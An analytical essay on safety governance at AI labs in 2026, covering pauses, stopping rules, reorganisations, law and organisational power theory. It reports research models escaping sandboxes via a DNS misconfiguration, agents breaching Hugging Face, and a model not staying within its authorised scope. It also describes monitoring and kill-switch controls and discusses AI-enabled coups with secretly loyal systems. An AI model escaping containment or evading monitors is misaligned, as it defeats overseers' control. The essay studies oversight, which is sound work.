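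By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and improves by being scored on them. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experiments stayed on hold, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

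The framework seems to require more than this. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level on 1 September. Yet some Astra training and evaluations had continued during August because they already met the new security requirements.

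OpenAI has two defences. It had not yet formally designated Astra as Critical in August, and the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which it published with the designation. The first defence is weaker because OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, that out of caution it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that standard, the halt should have applied from 7 August.

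On the second, the company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was still preparing the next version in mid-August. It therefore had to work out what a Critical standard required while building a model that needed one. Since leadership makes all final decisions under the framework, the people who wanted Astra could also decide when the safeguards were good enough to end the halt.

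Public accounts attribute the August pause to the company. They do not specify who ordered it, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether the board's committee voted. Altman may have proposed the pause himself or given in to others who did.

### Stopping a run within minutes

The August measures also gave staff much lower in the company a way to stop work. OpenAI's monitoring system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams must try to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't do so within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security.

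The 30-minute rule reverses the usual default by stopping work when there is uncertainty and requiring whoever wants to continue to produce the evidence. The people on duty have something close to a veto, but it applies only to one run and for one kind of reason. They can stop a model that seems to be escaping, but they cannot refuse to train a model because they think training it is a bad idea.

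OpenAI needed its stopping procedures the next month. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and got limited access to the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

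Staff following a procedure can deal with an alert in the first few minutes, but only senior executives could plausibly order an 11-day stop to the company's most valuable work. Again, the accounts don't name these executives or identify who judged that it was safe to restart.

OpenAI has since built a control that stops further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction. It sits in the shared computing infrastructure, so it works even if the research team hasn't built its own off switch. The company also replayed the July attack through its new monitoring. In the replay, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but it somewhat overstates how well the system would detect an unfamiliar attack, because the engineers who improved it already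 knew what this one looked like.

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines that included automatic pauses for affected runs. They covered only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of a finished model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A missing safety case would stop a release, as an unresolved alert stops a run, only if the lab had to produce one before each stage rather than just aspiring to do so.

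### GPT-6.1 Astra and the November requirements

The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives this model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

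This is the clearest case at OpenAI of a test result stopping a product. The decision may well have followed the framework, with evaluators reporting a problem, the Safety Advisory Group advising against release, and leadership agreeing. But executives had other reasons to hold back a model that acted outside its limits, including that another public hacking incident would have been very expensive.

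Altman had also committed himself to caution by then. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, Axios, 2026) reports that on 12 September he, Amodei, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Shelving the model was consistent with what he said he wanted, so it doesn't show what would have happened if he had wanted to release it.

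The November post also set out a new sequence of three stages for models: research in sealed environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before each move.

OpenAI's wording is less strict about who conducts the review, saying that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. This allows the group to review them but doesn't require it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group already receives the reports for releases. When systems move from research into internal use, the framework covers only some of them, such as AI agents that substantially extend what the company's models can do. A research executive might be able to approve the rest without the group seeing them.

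### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next frontier model in January instead of November. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect its weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

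Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while it continued testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Under a new trial rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances its capabilities before using that model to help build more powerful successors.

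Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, that nobody outside will see the day the run starts, and that Anthropic alone judges when its safety work is finished. The 14-day rule has a similar gap, because it exempts safety and alignment research, and the company itself decides what counts as that and what counts as capabilities research. The post also notes that Anthropic kept releasing new Claude models in the meantime, so the delay had not yet interrupted sales.

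According to the same post, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month. If this is the same delay, Anthropic had decided on it and disclosed it at least five weeks before receiving any praise for it, which makes it unlikely that Amodei invented the delay for publicity. This doesn't show that six weeks was the right length. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart.

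Amodei announced the decision as chief executive, in an essay under his own name. Reports of it don't mention a finding by the Responsible Scaling Officer, a vote of the board's safety and risk committee or a request from the trust. He has also promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how Amodei would realise that this had happened. The complaint is fair, because a stopping rule that depends on one person's judgment fails if that judgment is wrong.

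### Whether a safety body overruled anyone

There is no public evidence that a safety body in any of these episodes stopped something the chief executive wanted to continue. OpenAI's pauses followed a serious incident and a frightening test result, and Anthropic's delay came from a chief executive who had spent months calling for a slower pace. The episodes show that both companies can pause or delay work when the person in charge wants to, which was not in dispute.

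The safety bodies may still have had a lot of influence. If the Safety Advisory Group told Altman in September that it would not recommend GPT-6.1 Astra, and he then withdrew the model, the group had real authority over the outcome without overruling him. An executive might also drop a plan because he expects an objection, which would leave no record of a disagreement. The absence of open conflict is therefore weak evidence of how much influence these groups have. Dated recommendations would be better evidence, especially one that preceded the decision and opposed an executive's position.

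The only well-documented attempt to override a chief executive at these labs is still the 2023 dismissal of Altman by OpenAI's board. The board used its right to dismiss him, not a safety framework, and the dismissal lasted five days.

### What law adds

Laws on frontier AI mostly make labs write down who is responsible for what. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assign four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight at board level, ownership by executives, support and monitoring by staff, and independent assurance. They also agree to give the people in these roles enough resources. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

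OpenAI gives the oversight job to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is the legal provider of its most capable models in the EU. Those directors could in principle object to offering a model in Europe, but they probably could not stop a training run in the United States that the parent company's executives had ordered.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance that ensures they follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. More importantly, the state's attorney general can now enforce promises that executives could once drop quietly.

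Penalizing labs for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write loose ones. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two documents, one for the law and one of their own. thezvi complains that Anthropic has shown it will make one submission for the law and another "for real". OpenAI says it keeps two because its practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. Its legal document is broader in at least one respect. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while severe harm in the Preparedness Framework begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

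However, the legal document mostly refers back to the Preparedness Framework on who decides, and that framework gives the chief executive the final say. Material changes to it go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight". OpenAI commits to publishing them within 30 days, so the public would learn of a weaker rule after the company had adopted it.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which can establish whether a lab followed its procedure. Outsiders currently have to take this on trust. But if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised against a release, and the chief executive read the advice and released the model anyway, an auditor would have to report that OpenAI had followed its rules. Audits help most where the rules give someone other than the chief executive a veto.

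The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has had at least some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced its agreements with the four outside assessors.

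Amodei has proposed that regulators be able to block training and internal use, as well as commercial releases, when they judge the risk unacceptable. This would go much further than the European Commission's current power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, which applies only to products on sale. A regulator with this veto would need staff who understand the models well enough to know when to use it.

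California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that the cause was a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI maintains that its new requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence in them. If the case reaches discovery, the company may have to hand over the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, which outsiders could then compare with what the executives did.

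## Where a safety team's influence comes from

A safety team that can only advise may still get its way if executives need something from it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto, but a chief executive who cannot judge a model's safety has to rely on the group or find someone else who can. Sociologists have studied this kind of dependence between departments for decades, mostly in factories, universities and banks, and their work gives some idea of which safety teams executives are likely to listen to.

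### Strategic contingencies theory

In the early 1960s the French sociologist Michel Crozier described state tobacco factories where fixed rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and they kept the knowledge to themselves. This gave them far more power than their rank suggested, because breakdowns were the one event that regularly stopped work.

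Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, turned observations like Crozier's into a general theory. They treated an organisation as a set of interdependent departments and looked for the sources of power in the division of labour, not in the personalities of bosses. In their theory, a department becomes more powerful the better it copes with uncertainty, the more central it is, and the harder it is to replace.

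Coping can mean preventing a problem, forecasting it, or absorbing the damage afterwards. A sales department, for example, can sign long contracts to keep orders steady, predict next year's orders, or find new buyers when a big customer leaves. A department gains no power from facing a lot of uncertainty if it can't do anything about that uncertainty.

Centrality has two parts. Pervasiveness is the number of other departments a unit's work connects with, and immediacy is how quickly and badly the final product suffers if the unit stops working. Accounting at a brewery is pervasive because every department sends it invoices, but its immediacy is low because the brewery would keep producing beer for weeks without it. Replaceability is whether the organisation could get someone else to do the same work.

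*Structural conditions of intraorganizational power* (Hinings, Hickson and colleagues, 1974) tested the theory on 28 departments in seven manufacturing firms, most of them breweries. The study used interviews and questionnaires to measure how much influence the engineering, marketing, production and accounting departments had in each firm, and how far each department met the theory's conditions. Coping with uncertainty was the best single predictor of power, though the most powerful departments also scored well on the other conditions. Immediacy mattered more than pervasiveness.

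This is decent support for the theory, but 28 departments is a small sample. Managers who already see a department as powerful may also describe its work as indispensable, and a survey at one point in time can't show which came first. A later study, *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990), used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities. It found partial support for a modified version of the theory, in which how much power the conditions give a unit depends on whether it actually controls something critical.

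In *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, Clegg argued that the theory is still open to an older complaint about this kind of research, that it neglects the processes by which people exercise power. The objection applies well to AI labs, because their executives have a lot of freedom to decide whether an uncertain future danger is a problem for this quarter, whereas a brewery's managers cannot choose whether broken machines matter.

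### Which safety teams executives need

Safety teams often increase executives' uncertainty. In August 2026, OpenAI's evaluators could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which left the company's leaders with a problem. Security engineers gave them a way to continue training by building more secure environments. Executives needed the evaluators for one important judgment but needed the engineers every day afterward, so the theory would predict that the engineers' power lasts longer.

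Safety teams also differ in how soon their work affects the company's products. If the team that runs a chatbot's filter stops work, the company soon has a product it can't safely sell, but an alignment researcher can spend a month on an experiment that fails without delaying a launch. A lab can change this by requiring safety reviews between stages, as OpenAI did, so that reviewers can hold up the people waiting for the review.

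But the rule requires a review, not a particular team's approval. If executives can get the review from a more agreeable group, the original reviewers lose most of their leverage. Having rare skills doesn't guarantee leverage either. Few people can do good alignment research, but an executive who doesn't think the company needs that research this year has little reason to keep them.

A safety team's influence depends on how its members behave as well as on their position. *How Experts Gain Influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) follows risk managers at two large British banks over several years. At one bank, the risk managers built tools that people in the business could understand, changed them in response to feedback, and explained the results in person. They came to take part in important decisions. Risk managers at the other bank had plenty of technical expertise, but their tools and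 advice stayed more remote from the business, and they gained less influence.

The equivalent at a lab would be an evaluation team that knows the launch schedule, gives the head of research a result she can use, and is in the room when she reads it. This kind of influence is easier to build at a bank, because loans go bad often enough for colleagues to learn whose warnings were worth hearing. A team warning of an AI catastrophe has no such record to point to. Experts may also become welcome by softening their advice, and an evaluator whom nobody ever finds inconvenient may influence minor decisions but not the important ones.

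### Budgets and power

Pfeffer and Salancik (1974), in *Organizational Decision Making as a Political Process*, studied how the University of Illinois divided its budget among 29 departments. They measured power by asking department heads for their opinions and by counting seats on important committees. More powerful departments got a larger share of the money, even after the researchers accounted for workload, such as the number of students taught.

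In a companion paper the same year, they found that the best predictor of a department's power was its ability to bring in outside grants and contracts. Power had the most effect on how resources were divided when those resources were scarce and many departments wanted them.

Computing power at a lab is scarce. A product team brings in revenue, and a team that trains better models attracts investors. A safety team mostly consumes computing power, although it may save the company from an expensive accident. If a lab's budget works like the university's, safety teams should do badly when computing power is short, whatever the merits of their experiments. The comparison is imperfect because a university has no chief executive who can move a fifth of the budget by announcing it, and OpenAI's leaders announced something like that.

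### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, under Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The company gave the team four years and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because the number of chips set aside would not grow with the lab's total. If a lab has 10,000 chips on the day of such an announcement, sets aside 2,000, and doubles its stock every year, the 2,000 are 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The wording also set no timetable, so a company could deliver very little in the first year and say that most of the chips would come later.

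About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never fulfilled the commitment. Its leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team was using much less than the promised 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

Leike resigned that month and explained why on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

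Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman then issued a longer statement that defended OpenAI's record and called for careful testing and better security, but gave no figure for the team's computing power. A few days later, in a safety update for a summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) wrote that safety work had "always happened across OpenAI". If so, one team's allocation understates the company's total spending on safety, but that doesn't answer the complaint that this team had not received what OpenAI had promised it.

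The evidence that OpenAI fell short is fairly good. Leike complained under his own name, his account agrees with what the unnamed sources said, and the company did not publish numbers to refute it. The reason is less certain, because other teams were probably short of chips too, and a refused request does not show that executives singled out safety research.

Strategic contingencies theory offers an explanation that doesn't assume anyone was hostile to safety. According to Kommersant, in late 2023 OpenAI's Safety Systems group dealt with misuse of existing models, while Superalignment dealt with future, superintelligent ones. Superalignment was working on a huge uncertainty, but no product launch depended on its results, and no other unit needed it to resolve that uncertainty by a particular date.

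The team had also lost its most powerful supporter. Sutskever, a director when OpenAI made the promise, lost his board seat after Altman's return and could no longer fight for chips. Altman was less personally attached to the work. He later told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports.

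The losses went beyond one team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He thought people were giving up individually, without coordinating. A unit that loses half its people this way gains little from their departures, because executives never face a joint threat to quit like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

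### What moved in 2026

Altman restated the 20% commitment in the summer of 2024, this time for safety work across the whole company. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* gave the figure as "up to" 20%, while Altman's post said "at least". Under either wording, no single team could now claim the chips, and the company could count a lot of ordinary engineering towards the total.

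A different 20% figure appeared in August 2026, when The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If that work would otherwise use 40 of every 100 chips, the monitoring takes another 8.

That month, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. Mark Chen, who leads research at the company, reportedly put the shift at 5–10% of its computing resources. This figure describes a change, so outsiders can't tell from it what share safety had before or has now. It is also unclear how much of the shifted computing power goes to monitoring, which is useful but gives researchers no chips for experiments.

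| Figure | Share of what | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (2023) | Computing power secured by July 2023, over four years | The Superalignment effort |
| 20% (2024) | The company's computing resources | Safety work across OpenAI |
| About 20% (2026) | Computing cost of the monitored work | The monitoring system |
| 5–10% (2026) | Computing resources, apparently company-wide | Work that OpenAI counts as safety |

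Restricting a dangerous model does not automatically free chips for safety research. In the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments, the chips allocated to models of its class fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by about 2%.

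Mathur reports that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models). In November it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders. A hundred people is about 2% of Anthropic's headcount, though a larger share of its technical staff.

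The transfer of team leaders may be worth more than the headcount alone, because these leaders know how the training systems work and their former colleagues are used to listening to them. But an executive who can assign 100 people to safety in November can also move them back a few months later, and the reports don't mention any new right for safety staff to object to that.

These shifts fit the theory quite well. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could not run some of its most valuable work until someone had made it secure, so containment became urgent for the research teams too. Superalignment's work was never urgent for them in this way. The theory also implies that safety staff could lose influence again once the immediate problem is under control, even if the long-term danger is growing.

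### AI labour as a substitute for staff

Safety staff also have influence because labs need scarce researchers, many of whom care about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible as long as labs compete for people.

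AI systems that do research would weaken a safety team's influence by making its members easier to replace. OpenAI's Superalignment team itself planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human one. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reports that the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher, needing less human input, by March 2028.

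Suppose Tarn, the invented lab, has 700 employees and cannot operate with fewer than 500. Any 201 of them can stop the company by leaving together. If AI systems allow it to operate with 100, then 601 have to leave, and a safety team of 40 has little leverage when it threatens to resign.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes this reasoning much further, considering how small groups, possibly including the leaders of AI companies, could use AI to seize control of a country. It starts from the premise that people who want to seize power have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The events at OpenAI in 2023 show how strong a mass refusal can be inside a company, although the staff there used their strength to bring back a chief executive rather than to restrain one.

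The next premise is that AI systems will be able to do the work of these helpers. This is already partly true of AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that AI now does experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding. But he would not let it design a complex system by itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. Soldiers, officials and construction workers also do physical work that software can't simply take over.

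A plotter would also need the AI systems to obey. Davidson and his co-authors worry that leaders could make the systems loyal to particular people, perhaps secretly. Developers can instead train models to refuse illegal orders, but the same leaders may control the training. At present, a plotter would also have reason to worry about depending on a model as unreliable as GPT-6.1 Astra.

Finally, a small group needs access that others lack. A company's best model is usually available inside the company first, and executives can restrict who uses it. If AI speeds up AI research, the gap between internal and public models may widen. A rival only a few months behind might soon have similar systems, but that is reassuring only if a few months is too short to do anything irreversible and the rival's leaders would use their systems to resist.

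The argument for an outright coup therefore depends on several uncertain assumptions all being true. It is easier to argue that executives could keep a project running after the safety staff had quit. They would need only AI that is good enough at research and engineering, not soldiers or secret loyalties. Pachocki has a similar worry. He expects a handful of people to be able to do work that once took huge organisations, and calls the result "extremely concentrated power".

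Automation favours whoever controls the chips and the weights. In a dispute, that could be a board, a cloud provider or a government rather than the chief executive. If AI had been able to do most of OpenAI's work in 2023, the staff's threat to join Microsoft would have put much less pressure on the board, and the directors might have won.

Davidson and his co-authors propose setting rules for how AI systems may be used, auditing the systems for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the most capable ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to know how AI is speeding up research inside the labs. Public knowledge helps, but it doesn't give anyone inside a lab the power to refuse.

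Crozier's factories suggest that automation could also make a few employees more powerful. Machines did most of the work there, and the people who could fix them were the hardest to do without. At a lab, the equivalent might be the people who can tell whether an AI doing research has produced sound results or is trying to escape. OpenAI already tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact other agents. The people who check those tests will have some leverage as long as executives need people to do it.

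## Independent safety units and safety inside research

Executives can strengthen or weaken a safety team by changing who its head reports to. The head of an independent safety unit does not report to the executives whose work the unit checks. Integrated safety staff report within the research or product organisation they check. OpenAI moved towards integration in July 2026 and within six weeks denied shutting down one of its best-known safety teams.

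### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that his work covered aligning models and testing them for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 he told staff that he was leaving.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that Wired obtained that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been a vice president of research and the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

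Chen's reason was speed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. He told Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Placing safety inside research is a sensible answer to a real problem. If the head of safety at Tarn, the invented lab, worked for the head of research, she might help plan a training run instead of hearing about it afterwards.

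It isn't clear whether safety or research gained control over the other. Glaese came from alignment, so one could see the change as a safety researcher gaining authority over part of research. But she is now also responsible for research progress, and a delay on safety grounds could count against her in that role.

The change was probably also less of a break than the headlines suggested, since Stan counted it as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Heidecke left after the reorganisation, but not necessarily because of it.

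### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told several outlets, including ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

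Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, added the denial to an article based on the Financial Times report and noted that neither side disputed the new division of work. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The subjects OpenAI listed are the three areas its Preparedness Framework tracks, so someone is responsible for each one.

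They disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February, stayed at OpenAI but moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. If so, the team no longer has its own head, and the subject leads now report directly to someone who runs all of safety systems. OpenAI and a former member could then honestly disagree about whether the team still exists.

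A better test is whether the subject leads still share a budget and staff, and whether anyone combines their findings into one assessment. Some dangers span several subjects. The attack on Hugging Face required hacking skill, but it also involved agents acting outside their instructions, which alignment researchers study. Constantin worried mainly that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI could reply that Jain has it and that the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on every subject, but Jain has many other duties, and the group depends on what the reports contain.

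Greg Brockman defended the change as creating "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The article also repeats an unnamed source's description of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. Adnkronos saw a pattern, because OpenAI had already dissolved Superalignment and other safety-minded teams. One of these was Mission Alignment, whose seven employees moved elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

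About a week after the reported disbanding, OpenAI disclosed information about Astra's cyber capabilities. This counts against the most alarming interpretation, because someone was still running the tests and the leadership was still acting on bad news.

The old arrangement had a mixed record too. Brockman wrote in a blog post that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. That misjudgment presumably dates mostly from the time when Preparedness was undisputedly a team. But this is weak evidence about independence, because a distinct team isn't necessarily independent.

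### The arguments for each arrangement

The argument for independence has three premises. The first is that deadlines bias executives who are responsible for launches, because they want to believe that a model they have promised to ship is safe. The second is that reviewers come under the same pressure if those executives decide their pay and promotion. The third is that a separate reporting line removes this pressure, so independent reviewers will report problems that integrated ones would play down.

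Supporters of integration focus more on what reviewers know. Safety staff who work inside research see models sooner and in more detail, so they can change a plan while that is still easy. Researchers are also more likely to listen to people who do the same technical work and understand why a suggestion might fail.

These arguments concern different steps in catching a problem. Somebody has to notice it and then press for a fix, even though that may delay a launch. Suppose Tarn's integrated reviewers notice 80% of serious flaws but press for fixes to only half of those, so they deal with 40% of the flaws. Independent reviewers who notice half the flaws and press for fixes to 80% of those also deal with 40%.

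If Tarn could combine the access of integrated reviewers with the freedom of independent ones, it would deal with 64% of problems (0.8 × 0.8). These numbers are invented, and access and freedom may be hard to combine, because researchers might tell a freer reviewer less. Still, a lab whose reviewers notice nearly all problems but don't report them needs a different reform from one whose reviewers are willing to speak up but know too little.

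### Deadlines, promotion and the separate line

OpenAI's leaders and their critics agree that the schedule is tight. David Robinson, who resigned after overseeing the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, described working life there as "perpetual sprints", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he considered staying to fight for a different approach but found this close to impossible at the company's pace. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

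Robinson left in protest, so his account is slanted, but Chen's memo supports what he says about the pace of releases. The two men drew opposite lessons from that pace. Chen thought it made it more important for safety staff to work inside research, while Robinson wanted labs to become more like nuclear power plants, with layers of protection against any one person's mistake.

It is harder to tell whether the pace distorts judgment. Some research leaders have publicly argued for restraint. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in an essay that OpenAI published, and wrote that the company would withhold further scaling unilaterally if necessary. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it had merged safety and research, so a lab that integrates the two can still hold back a model. But these examples come from the months after the Hugging Face attack, when caution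 also helped the company's reputation. A fairer test would be whether OpenAI shows the same restraint when there has been no recent incident and a competitor has just released a better model.

The premise about promotion is plausible because most people hesitate to embarrass the person who writes their performance review, though outsiders know little about how labs rate their evaluators. Safety researchers at labs are in a better position than most because other employers want to hire them, but those waiting for valuable shares to vest have a reason to stay on good terms with their managers.

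The claim about the separate reporting line is the weakest part of the argument. At OpenAI, a head of safety who reported to Sam Altman instead of a research executive would escape some of the pressure from research, but Altman is responsible for launches as well as safety. Independent reviewers may also own shares whose value depends on those launches, and their colleagues will still ask them when the tests will be finished. A reporting line to the board's safety committee removes more pressure than one to the chief executive.

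### Access, early influence and credibility

The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed behaviour that Anthropic later found during internal use. This supports the claim that closeness helps, because people who work with a model for weeks see things that a scheduled review will miss.

However, a company can give reviewers access to the same logs and model versions as researchers, whoever the reviewers report to. According to ITPro, OpenAI has promised its outside assessors some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code and unfinished versions of models. A lab that can give this access to another organisation's employees can also give it to its own independent unit.

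Informal access is harder to create by rule. A researcher may mention an odd result to a colleague over lunch but not to an inspector. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that people will share less when their interests differ. Integration may therefore bring out more information, but it may do so by making reviewers care about the same things as researchers, in which case they will object to less of what they learn.

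The claim about early influence is stronger. An independent unit that reviews a finished model can recommend only expensive changes, whereas someone at the planning meeting can suggest a different design. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should require structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Such a rule would involve safety staff before release, whoever they report to. But people can write the documentation after they have made all the important design choices, so the rule only partly substitutes for having safety staff at the planning meeting.

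Credibility is another reason to integrate safety work into research, at least for building safeguards. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that early in 2026 OpenAI had some of its best engineers build a highly secure sandbox, an isolated environment for running models. OpenAI later assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. A separate safety unit would struggle to attract that many good engineers, and colleagues might not trust what it built.

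The interviewer then asked why OpenAI had not used its models to attack its own sandbox before the agents escaped. Brockman answered that the work had run inside a sandbox. He added that OpenAI had since made changes, including getting teams to work "together very tightly in a loop". Close teamwork may be the right lesson for building defences, but engineers who design a sandbox are poorly placed to imagine how it fails. A tester who had no part in designing the sandbox, and whose bonus depended on escaping it, might have found the gap.

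### Risk officers at banks

Banks had this argument before AI labs did, and economists could compare many banks with different arrangements. A bank's chief risk officer judges whether its loans and trades could ruin it, often against the wishes of the people who earn money from them.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored the risk management of 72 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid executives, and earned close to what the chief executive earned. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee had relevant experience and met often.

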